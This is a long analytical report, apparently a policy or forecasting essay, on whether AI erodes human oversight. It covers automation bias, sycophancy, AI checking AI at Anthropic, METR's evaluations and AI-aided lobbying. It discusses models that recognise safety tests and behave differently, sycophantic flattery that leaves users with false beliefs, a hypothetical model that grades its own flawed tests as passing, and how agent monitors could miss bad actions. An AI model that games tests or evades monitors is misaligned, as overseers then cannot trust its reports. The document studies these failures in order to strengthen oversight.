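*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment in which high-school students received maths puzzles along with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. The students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. Some had first read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, but this did not reduce their over-reliance. An agency therefore can't assume that a short training course will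 stop its staff from accepting wrong suggestions.

Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Valerio Capraro and other researchers in France and Italy found that access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% while confidence rose from 30% to 76%, and paying people for correct answers barely helped. The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use, where most advice is better than this. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more relevant to oversight, because "we don't know whether this model is safe" is sometimes the correct finding, and a regulator who can't reach it will approve or refuse a model without good grounds.

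Expertise seems to help people recognize bad advice. In *Do as AI say*, an experiment on physicians, radiologists marked down inaccurate advice about two and a half times as heavily as internal and emergency medicine doctors did. Only the radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI. A low rating doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, but the result fits the idea that people need to know a subject to catch a machine's mistakes in it. Skill loss and automation bias could therefore reinforce each other, because people who accept more of a machine's answers get less practice and become less able to spot the wrong ones.

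The design of the tool also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of using AI to help people check facts, in cases where the AI was unsure of its judgement. When people saw only the evidence the AI had collected, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases the AI had judged correctly, and hardly changed on cases it had got wrong. Some other formats helped more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

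However, hiding the AI's answer can make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two best answers did 17.4 points better than unaided people on questions the model got right, with no clear gain on the rest. They also adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. Dividing each question into smaller tasks, without showing the model's answers, avoided this pattern. But on the questions the model got right, people then did about 25 points worse than those who saw its answers, so a manager who wants good average results will be tempted to show them.

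An AI's explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes the AI's mistake easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found less over-reliance when an explanation highlighted where the AI's route through a maze crossed a wall. Few faults in a safety report are that easy to see, so explanations may help less there.

Laws that require human oversight mostly leave these problems to the agencies. Spatola notes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana have been developing rules for governments' own use of AI, including requirements for human review. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, neither Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nor the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST addresses how AI changes the judgement of the person overseeing it. An agency could comply with such a rule by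 having an official sign every decision, without ever finding out whether the official would have caught a mistake.

### Flattery and deference

An AI assistant can also weaken someone's judgement by agreeing with her. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a more neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict. It mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may explain why. Yet its users trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

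This gives some support to Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI isolates colleagues from one another. If two members of a safety team disagree about a test result and each consults an assistant that takes her side, they may find it harder to settle the disagreement. But the experiment was about quarrels with friends, which differ from disputes about data, and nobody seems to have repeated it with professional disagreements.

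Records of ordinary use suggest that the worst cases are rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for those that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really her own, or with actions that didn't fit her values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually the model had flattered the user by confirming what she already believed, for example that she was the victim of a conspiracy. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief. The true figure is probably higher, since people who act on bad advice may never return to report it.

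Few conversations carry a severe risk of false beliefs, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Because developers use such ratings in training, this is another case of Christiano's worry about goals that are easy to measure. Moderate and severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, at least in conversations on which users had left feedback, though the researchers don't know why.

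The study is less reassuring about oversight than its low percentages make it seem. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development, and an evaluator's work is more like software development. But the researchers first screened out purely technical uses, because they were studying whether people lose touch with reality or with their own values. An engineer who accepts a wrong test result from Claude would probably not be counted. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, whose product they studied. The team also used an Anthropic model to classify the conversations, though its ratings were usually close to human ones.

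### Fake crowds and shared facts

Overseers also need other people to accept the same facts. A regulator who has correctly found a fault still has to convince a minister or a court, and her decision is harder to enforce if half the country thinks the fault is made up.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about *swarms*, coordinated groups of AI agents that pose as people online. Older propaganda either needed staff to write it or was repetitive enough for readers to recognise. AI can cheaply produce falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than those written by people, and a swarm could adapt to the community it had joined. A journalist reading about a new safety rule might see hundreds of apparently independent people complaining about it and mistake their complaints for public opinion.

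Research on earlier campaigns gives reason to doubt that this would change many minds. In 2023, Eady and colleagues compared Americans' answers to repeated surveys with the posts from fake Russian accounts that the same people could have seen on Twitter before the 2016 election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. The people who saw these posts were mostly strong partisans already, and they saw far more posts from ordinary news outlets and politicians.

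Those accounts mostly broadcast messages, whereas a swarm could hold conversations, and conversations with AI do change opinions. But the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were paid for their attention, and most of the effect had gone within months. A swarm would have to find people willing to talk to strangers about policy and then keep talking to them. This may be possible, since software can keep a conversation going indefinitely, but nobody has shown that it works on a large scale. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines influence campaigns in Mali and Ethiopia, still calls swarms a "plausible near-future escalation" and describes their full capabilities as emerging. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say the outcome is "not predetermined".

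The evidence that AI is destroying shared facts is weaker than the evidence that it affects skills. The studies of conspiracy theories and news headlines found that AI also corrects false beliefs. But the average effect on millions of voters may be the wrong measure of the risk to oversight. A swarm that changed no votes could still succeed if it convinced a few legislators that their constituents hated a safety law. The legislators could commission a poll to check, which is one reason to think that institutions with some money and patience are less exposed than the public.

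### Why oversight may differ from navigation

People have long been losing skills to tools, and total competence has usually gone up. Sharma and colleagues consider a lost skill a loss of power only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Navigating by the stars is their example of a skill that people with GPS can lose without losing power. Shen and Tamkin point out that when accountants gave up doing sums by hand, they could spend the time on better bookkeeping and tax strategies.

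The colonoscopy results partly support this objection. With AI switched on, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of procedures rather than 31.9%, and patients have more reason to care about that improvement than about how well their doctors would do without AI. Similarly, an inspector who finds 90% of faults with AI and 50% without it is more useful than one who always finds 60%, as long as the AI is available and works.

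People can usually tell when a navigation receiver fails, for example because it shows their ship on land, and it is no more likely to fail near rocks than anywhere else. An overseer of AI, however, may have to use a tool that has the same fault she is looking for. If her AI assistant is an earlier model from the company she regulates, the two models may share training data and methods, and so have the same blind spots.

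Suppose, using invented numbers, that a set of AI models contains 100 faults. The inspectors' AI tool has five of the same faults and is unlikely to point those out. Without AI, inspectors find 60% of each group, the five shared faults and the other 95. With AI, they find 90% of the other 95 but only 20% of the shared faults, because they have come to trust the tool.

| | Ordinary faults found (of 95) | Shared faults found (of 5) | All faults found |
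|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| With AI | 85.5 | 1 | 86.5 |

Inspectors have become much better at their job on average with the tool, so it would count as a success in any ordinary review. But their chance of missing a shared fault has doubled, from 40% to 80%. A forecaster who thinks a catastrophe would come from a shared fault should therefore use 80% as her probability that institutions fail.

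This makes oversight different from navigation only if such faults exist and inspectors become worse at finding them, and neither is certain. A tool from another developer may not share the fault, and one that shows only its evidence may not weaken inspectors' judgement. Inspectors might even find more of the shared faults than before if the AI handles the ordinary ones and they spend the time saved on the rest.

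It is also unclear whether more capable AI makes any of this worse. None of these studies compared how weaker and stronger systems affect people's skills. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from AI agents, which can finish a whole task with even less human involvement than a chatbot. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes, so its users get less practice at catching them but also have fewer to catch. The direct effect of greater capability could be strongly negative for the rare faults that both the system and its overseers miss, and positive for nearly everything else.

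### What records from an oversight body would show

Researchers could test whether reliance on AI erodes inspectors' expertise by following one oversight body for several years, starting before it adopts AI to establish a baseline. Every month, they would give each inspector a few files containing planted faults, some to review with AI and some without. Some of the faults would be ones the AI tool is known to miss. Ideally, a similar body that adopts AI a few years later would do the same exercise, because otherwise the effects of a budget cut or a change of director could be mistaken for effects of AI.

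An agency could combine the strengths of the two colonoscopy studies. The Polish method shows how well people perform without AI while they still use it elsewhere, and the Norwegian method shows whether their performance recovers after the AI is withdrawn. To apply the Norwegian method, the agency could take the tool away from a few inspectors at a time for a month or two.

| Result | Likely meaning |
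|---|---|
| Unassisted scores fall, but recover soon after the tool is gone | Inspectors are less attentive but still have the skill |
| Experienced inspectors keep their scores, but recruits never reach them | The body will lose its expertise as people retire |
| With AI, inspectors find more faults overall but fewer that the tool misses | Oversight is better on average and worse where a shared fault is the danger |
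| With AI, inspectors find more faults of both kinds | AI is strengthening oversight, even if unassisted scores fall |

The second result would take longest to appear because it depends on people retiring. It would also be the best evidence that an institution can end up with nobody able to check its AI, especially if the recruits' scores stayed low after the institution tried to train them.

Institutions that already use AI every day have missed the chance to record how well their staff worked before they had it. They could still randomly assign some new recruits to work without AI for their first year, then test both groups each year after that and compare the results. Some managers will resist, since the recruits without AI would probably get less done in that first year.

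## Whether developers and evaluators can still check what AI tells them

AI developers are the overseers closest to a new model, and they increasingly learn about it from work done by older models. A model can write code for its successor, run the successor's tests, grade the answers and draft the safety report that the developer uses to decide whether the successor is safe to release. This is circular unless someone checks the work without depending on the same model.

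Suppose a model has learned to count a task as done when a program runs without an error message, even if the program does the wrong thing. It writes a safety test that looks for error messages, reviews the test and finds nothing wrong, grades the new system by the same standard, and then drafts a report with a pass rate of 98%. The model has applied one mistaken idea four times without deceiving anyone, but an engineer who reads the report will think that four separate checks agreed.

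Using several checks gives less protection when they miss the same faults. As a hypothetical example, suppose four checks each miss 10% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, only one fault in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one model does all the checking, and all four checks miss the same 1% of faults as a result, at least one fault in 100 gets through, even though each check still misses 10% overall.

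| Checks | Serious faults that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| Four independent checks | 0.01% |
| Four checks with a shared blind spot | 1.01% |
| The same four, plus a fifth with the same blind spot | 1.00% |
| The same four, plus an independent check that catches only half of all faults | 0.50% |

A mediocre independent check helps much more here than another good one with the same blind spot. The developer can't detect a shared blind spot from the checks' individual records, because each of the original four catches 90% of faults either way.

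### How much developers rely on AI

The most detailed public figures come from one company, Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more lines of code don't always mean more useful work. But the number of lines is close to the right measure of how much work reviewers have. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read as carefully, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

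A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat website. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the tool clearly helps them notice faults. But Anthropic presents the bugs as its engineers' mistakes, so this is mostly evidence about how well Claude checks code written by people. Claude may be worse at checking its own code, because whatever led it to write a bug could also lead it to overlook that bug.

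Anthropic also uses Claude to judge how well Claude works. By its count, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. The Claude judge counted a session as a success if the model clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Staff have been correcting the model less and less, which Anthropic takes as a sign of better work. But they would also correct it less if automation bias had made them less watchful, and the success rate would rise in either case.

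Anthropic tested one of its AI judges for bias. Its researchers collected 129 moments when a person working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time. A judge that favoured Claude would have produced the same result, so the researchers repeated the exercise on 127 moments when the person had chosen well. This time the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore doesn't always side with Claude, but it could still make the same mistakes as the models in judging what good research looks like.

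In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can finish most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26% figure could be too high if Claude overrates its own contribution, or too low if staff don't record routine work that they hand over to it.

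The same release shows that people rarely look at what the agents do. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week. After further automated review, about 50 of these reach a person each week. Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million a week. People therefore see about one transcript in every one to two million through this channel.

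That may be enough if the monitors are good. But a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss most of the bad actions, and the published figures don't show which.

OpenAI also hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance "deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. It therefore expects AI to help control AI as well as make it more capable.

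Anthropic published remarks from its staff that suggest some of them are losing touch with the work. One hadn't written any code for about five months. Another missed asking colleagues for small favours, which fits Hartzog and Silbey's worry about isolation. A third described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Those are the days when someone most needs to understand what the model has done. Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, so they can't show how common the feeling is.

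### AI that does safety research

Developers may also get better at oversight by having AI do some of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People overseeing a highly capable AI system would face much the same problem.

The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97%. If the weak supervisor's accuracy were 60% and the strong model's 80%, the humans would have reached about 65% and the agents just over 79%.

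The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. They worked 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times what two people work in a week, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But the computing cost only about $18,000, and a company that could buy this much progress on many safety problems would have a much stronger safety team.

There are two reasons for caution. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. And people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which they could do because they had the correct answers. When a system knows more than its supervisors, nobody has those answers, so nobody can calculate the ceiling or tell whether a method has closed 97% of the gap or 23%. Christiano's point about easily measured goals also applies to safety research. AI will probably speed up the part that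 people can score, but they will still have to judge whether a good score means a safer model.

AI can also find faults faster than people can fix them. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of the security project Glasswing, and that the main difficulty in cyber defence is now patching them quickly enough. A safety team in the same position would notice more problems without being able to fix more of them before a release.

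The worst case of this circularity is a flaw that passes from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic says the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more common and harder to understand. It also says people may fail to build and verify the tools needed to detect this. Anthropic gives no probability for this scenario. Like most of Christiano's scenarios, it depends on AI that is already misaligned.

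### What outside evaluators can still measure

Evaluators outside the company could provide the independent check. Among them, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the longest public record of such work on Anthropic's models in 2026. Its best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds in half its attempts, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

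METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable models. It found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning the model could complete tasks that take a person that long. This was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Anthropic says time horizons have been doubling about every four months. At that rate, if METR wrote tasks ten times as long, each taking a person about a month of work (160 hours), a model would reach the new limit in about 13 months. METR would also have to pay people to spend a month on each task to measure how long it takes.

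Evaluators' ability to measure AI has declined only relative to what newer models can do. METR could still measure Claude Opus 3, which in March 2024 managed tasks that take people four minutes, as well as before. This problem is also distinct from alignment, because a perfectly obedient model would reach the limit of the tests just as quickly.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which frontier models detected safety evaluations with close to 80% accuracy, and adds that the models adjust their outputs accordingly. Recognising a test does not distort the result if the model still behaves as usual. But tests have always been better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one, and a model that behaves differently under test makes it even harder to show that an ability is missing.

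Outside evaluators can still catch ordinary mistakes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with crude answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests of the model supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field.

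Any reader who wanted to check could have found the counting error without special expertise. More importantly, METR had its own evidence. It says it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence.

However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* came out in May and doesn't apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers were already using in March.

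Later in the year, METR's researchers looked much more closely, spending about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is also very uncertain.

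Someone without this access would have had trouble seeing the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that a person looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate from the same kind of benchmark scores was 1.9 times because it included newer, unreleased models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

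Anthropic's employees weren't much better placed to judge how much AI helped them. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them, and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Overseers who can't tell how much a tool helps them will probably also struggle to tell how much they depend on it.

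Most readers can't check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. The public has to trust METR, which accepts no payment from developers but depends on them for access and for free use of their models.

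Evaluators also use the models they are evaluating. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, published an analysis of how much more productive AI had made Anthropic's researchers, and noted that Claude had checked the maths but no second person had. Algebra is easy to check, and he was right to tell his readers. But if evaluators routinely rely on models to check their work, they too could miss errors that the models tend to share.

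Evaluators' access has improved as models have become more capable, which is evidence against a simple decline in oversight. Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. METR's ability to check models in 2026 depended at least as much on what a company let it see as on how capable the models were.

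### When the overseer can't understand what is disclosed

Many proposals for AI oversight rely on disclosure, where the developer has to publish its test results and a regulator or the public acts on them. Rost argues that disclosure works only if the overseer can evaluate what she is shown, and that overseers become less able to do so as AI systems surpass the people who check them. He gives six reasons why an overseer may be unable to see what is going on.

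| Form of opacity | Cause | Rost's example | Would disclosure be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner keeps information secret | A sentencing tool protected as a trade secret | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices under one US regulator | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn broad principles into technical rules | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
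| Epistemic | Nobody has a reliable way to verify the facts | Inspectors can count centrifuges but not an AI system's abilities | No |
| Adversarial | The system recognises a test and behaves differently | Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | The developer sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets them | AI companies' voluntary commitments | No |

He mainly distinguishes the first four rows of the table from the last two. In the first four cases, he says, the difficulty lies in the information or the rules, and changing these changes what an overseer can see. In the last two, the party under scrutiny can adapt to disclosure or controls what the disclosure means. The table doesn't quite fit this distinction, since he says disclosure also fails in the epistemic case, where no party is adapting.

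People rely on experts they don't understand. A patient can't check her surgeon's reasoning, but she can ask whether other surgeons agree, how earlier operations went and whether the surgeon profits from recommending this one. Rost draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who proposed checks like these for deciding which experts to trust. These checks work because experts have rivals who can criticise them. Rost thinks a frontier AI system has no such rivals, and that its record comes largely from tests it may be able to game.

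He probably overstates this. Several companies build models of similar ability, and one company's model can criticise another's. People can also check some of a model's past work without a safety test, for example by seeing whether its code crashed a website. These checks have some value, but they are imperfect substitutes for a profession full of rivals, especially if the models share training data.

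A regulator with the legal power to recall an AI system can also do so without understanding how it works. For this reason, Rost expects good institutional design to protect the ability to correct AI systems better than it protects the ability to justify decisions about them. But a regulator who can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one will recall too many or too few.

Rost's evidence that opacity gets worse as AI becomes more capable is thin. He rated each arrangement on six criteria, such as accountability and resilience, and the table below shows how many of them each arrangement was strained or failing on. The table leaves out nuclear inspection, which he included only as an analogy.

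| Arrangement, from least to most capable AI | Criteria strained or failing (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | 3 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 |

Most of the trend comes from the last row. Rost points out that voluntary commitments may be weak because companies designed them that way. The US medical regulator, which does best, dates from 1906, so ranking the arrangements by age would fit the ratings about as well as ranking them by AI capability. Rost made all the ratings himself, using his own framework, and offers the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

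Self-referential opacity, in particular, doesn't seem to require capable AI. A chemical company that wrote its own safety standards and graded its own tests would be just as hard to oversee. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its analysis of where it stands against that policy. METR can disagree in public, but Anthropic wrote the threshold and will decide whether it has been crossed. Legislators could change that arrangement regardless of how capable the models are.

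METR's assessment of Anthropic is also a partial counterexample to Rost's spectrum. He says that finding proprietary secrecy around highly capable AI, of a kind that disclosure could fix, would count against his theory. Anthropic's redactions are secrecy of this kind, since METR had read the redacted evidence and used it. But disclosure wouldn't have settled everything, because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it.

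Rost makes one prediction that would help distinguish his explanation from the alternatives. If the problem is a system's ability to adapt to scrutiny, disclosure should remain an easy way to govern a very capable system that doesn't adapt, such as one that predicts how proteins fold. Governing a less capable system this way should be harder if it responds strategically. If he is right, forecasters should raise their estimates of institutional failure when systems might behave differently under test, rather than whenever systems become more capable. Most of that danger is already counted as misalignment risk.

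### Checks that don't depend on the same model

To break the circularity of using AI to check AI, people need some checks that fail in different cases from the model's own, but they wouldn't have to redo all of AI's work.

The most direct method is to plant faults and see which checks catch them. If a developer planted 1,000 faults and its four checks were independent, as in the invented example, it would usually find that every fault had been caught by at least one check. With the shared blind spot, about ten faults would get past all four. The test works only if the planted faults include the kind the model misses, so people or another company's model should invent them. An evaluator can test the systems that monitor a company's agents in the same way. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 exercise in which METR probed Anthropic's internal monitoring for weaknesses.

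Reading transcripts at random can miss many bad ones. Suppose people at Anthropic read 50 transcripts a week that the monitor had not flagged, and after a year had found nothing wrong. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 870 unflagged transcripts contained a problem they would recognise. With at least 50 million transcripts a week, that could still leave more than 50,000 bad ones weekly. They would learn more about the monitor by planting 300 bad transcripts. If it caught all 300, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of problems like those. Random reading is still worth doing because it can turn up a common problem that nobody thought to plant.

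Some checks don't need a judge, so an AI can't pass them by being persuasive. When Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up a piece of training code, the new code has to pass correctness checks that people fixed in advance. For some safety tests, a developer could similarly have people write the scoring rules before the new model exists and then recalculate a sample of results from the raw data. This would have exposed the model that treated a missing error message as success. It wouldn't help with questions that have no clear right answer, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tried.

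A model from another developer could review the code and grade the tests. Companies won't want to send confidential code to a competitor, but they could run a freely available model on their own machines. It would probably be weaker than their best model, but a weaker model can still help if its check is independent. In the invented example, an independent check that caught only half of all faults still halved the number that got through.

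More than one group of people needs to review confidential evidence. If Anthropic embeds evaluators from several organisations, each could study the material that the public can't see and write down its conclusions before talking to the others. They could then publish how far they agreed without revealing details that competitors could use. If they disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was less clear than it seemed from any one report, and a regulator would know which questions to ask before the next release.

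## Whether AI helps companies capture their regulators

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry she regulates instead of the public. A captured regulator can have good evidence that a model is dangerous and still let the company release it. Capture is much older than AI, so finding it in AI policy wouldn't by itself show that capable AI weakens oversight. To show that, we would need evidence that AI makes capture easier for AI companies than it is for equally rich companies that sell something else.

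AI could plausibly help companies capture their regulators in two ways. It makes letters and legal arguments easy to produce, and governments have begun to draft rules using models made by companies they may have to regulate. But the best-known case of AI-aided lobbying falls well short of proof, and the large sums that AI companies and investors now spend on elections look much like other industries' spending.

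### What counts as capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as the result of capture only if it goes against the public interest and the industry's influence on policymakers is the reason. A company has therefore not captured officials if it persuades them to adopt a good rule, or if it lobbies for a bad rule that legislators would have passed anyway.

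They describe several ways a company can capture its regulators. It can offer money, such as campaign donations. It can control information by steering officials towards some problems and away from others, by withholding facts, or by sending more material than anyone can read. It can hire officials' staff or help pay for government posts. Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook, for example because they admire its executives. Companies can also reach officials indirectly, through the academics and journalists officials listen to.

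In early 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts mentioned setting the agenda as a way companies influence policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and withholding or selecting information in 9. Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules designed to keep out competitors.

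The interviews took place before AI companies and investors set up large campaign funds, so they are better evidence of which routes are possible than of how much companies use them now. The first condition is also hard to apply. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals. People who disagree about the goal will disagree about which policies count as capture.

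None of these routes requires AI. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for them in news articles about large international AI events and found 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. If the comparison is right, much of this influence would work just as well for a company without AI.

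To separate ordinary lobbying from lobbying that AI made more effective, a forecaster can imagine the same company with the same money, lawyers and friends in government, but with the software of ten years ago. If the company's campaign would have gone about as well, the real campaign is ordinary lobbying.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules that would have put fees on new gas appliances, starting at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters. The district's staff had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths by making the air cleaner. The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though it usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item.

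The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. The case became the standard example of AI being used to defeat a regulator, but the evidence is much stronger for some parts of the story than for others. Most of the evidence comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

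| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The emails came through CiviClick | Public records, district staff and the consultant who ran the campaign all agree | Established |
| AI wrote them | CiviClick offers AI help with letters, but its chief executive denies that the campaign used it for them | Unproven |
| Some of the named senders knew nothing about them | Three of the five people who answered the district said so | Likely, but nobody knows how many |
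| They changed the vote | Agency insiders think they almost certainly influenced it | Plausible |
| A gas company paid for them | The consultant is a partner in a firm that lobbies for the owner of Southern California Gas, but he hasn't said who paid | Unknown |

The district itself didn't conclude that AI had generated the comments, according to Planning Magazine. Its staff became suspicious after examining the emails' language and metadata, and contacted roughly 175 of the listed senders. Only five replied, so even if they were typical, the share of listed senders who knew nothing about their emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The five may not have been typical, since people who discover an email forged in their name have more reason to reply. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that those who didn't recognize their emails might have forgotten sending them.

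He also said that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 emails would mean that about 4% of them responded, and the campaign could have reached that number without using AI to invent senders. But he wouldn't explain how the campaign had found these people or produced the comments, citing confidentiality agreements.

The board had other reasons to vote no. Despite its title, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, and that many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about costs. The consultant, Matt Klink, said that almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules. But one changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small influence from the emails could have mattered.

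Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area also said they hadn't written letters that a business group's campaign had sent in their names through another platform, Speak4. The group denied using AI. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, describes a similar case in North Carolina, where some people knew nothing of emails sent in their names to support a gas pipeline. These reports are better evidence of impersonation than of AI writing, since a consultant could have impersonated people ten years ago with a mailing list and a form letter.

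AI would vary the letters in an organised campaign, so officials could no longer recognise one by its identical letters. Overloading officials with information came up in only one of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, but at the time, thousands of different letters would have cost a company much more.

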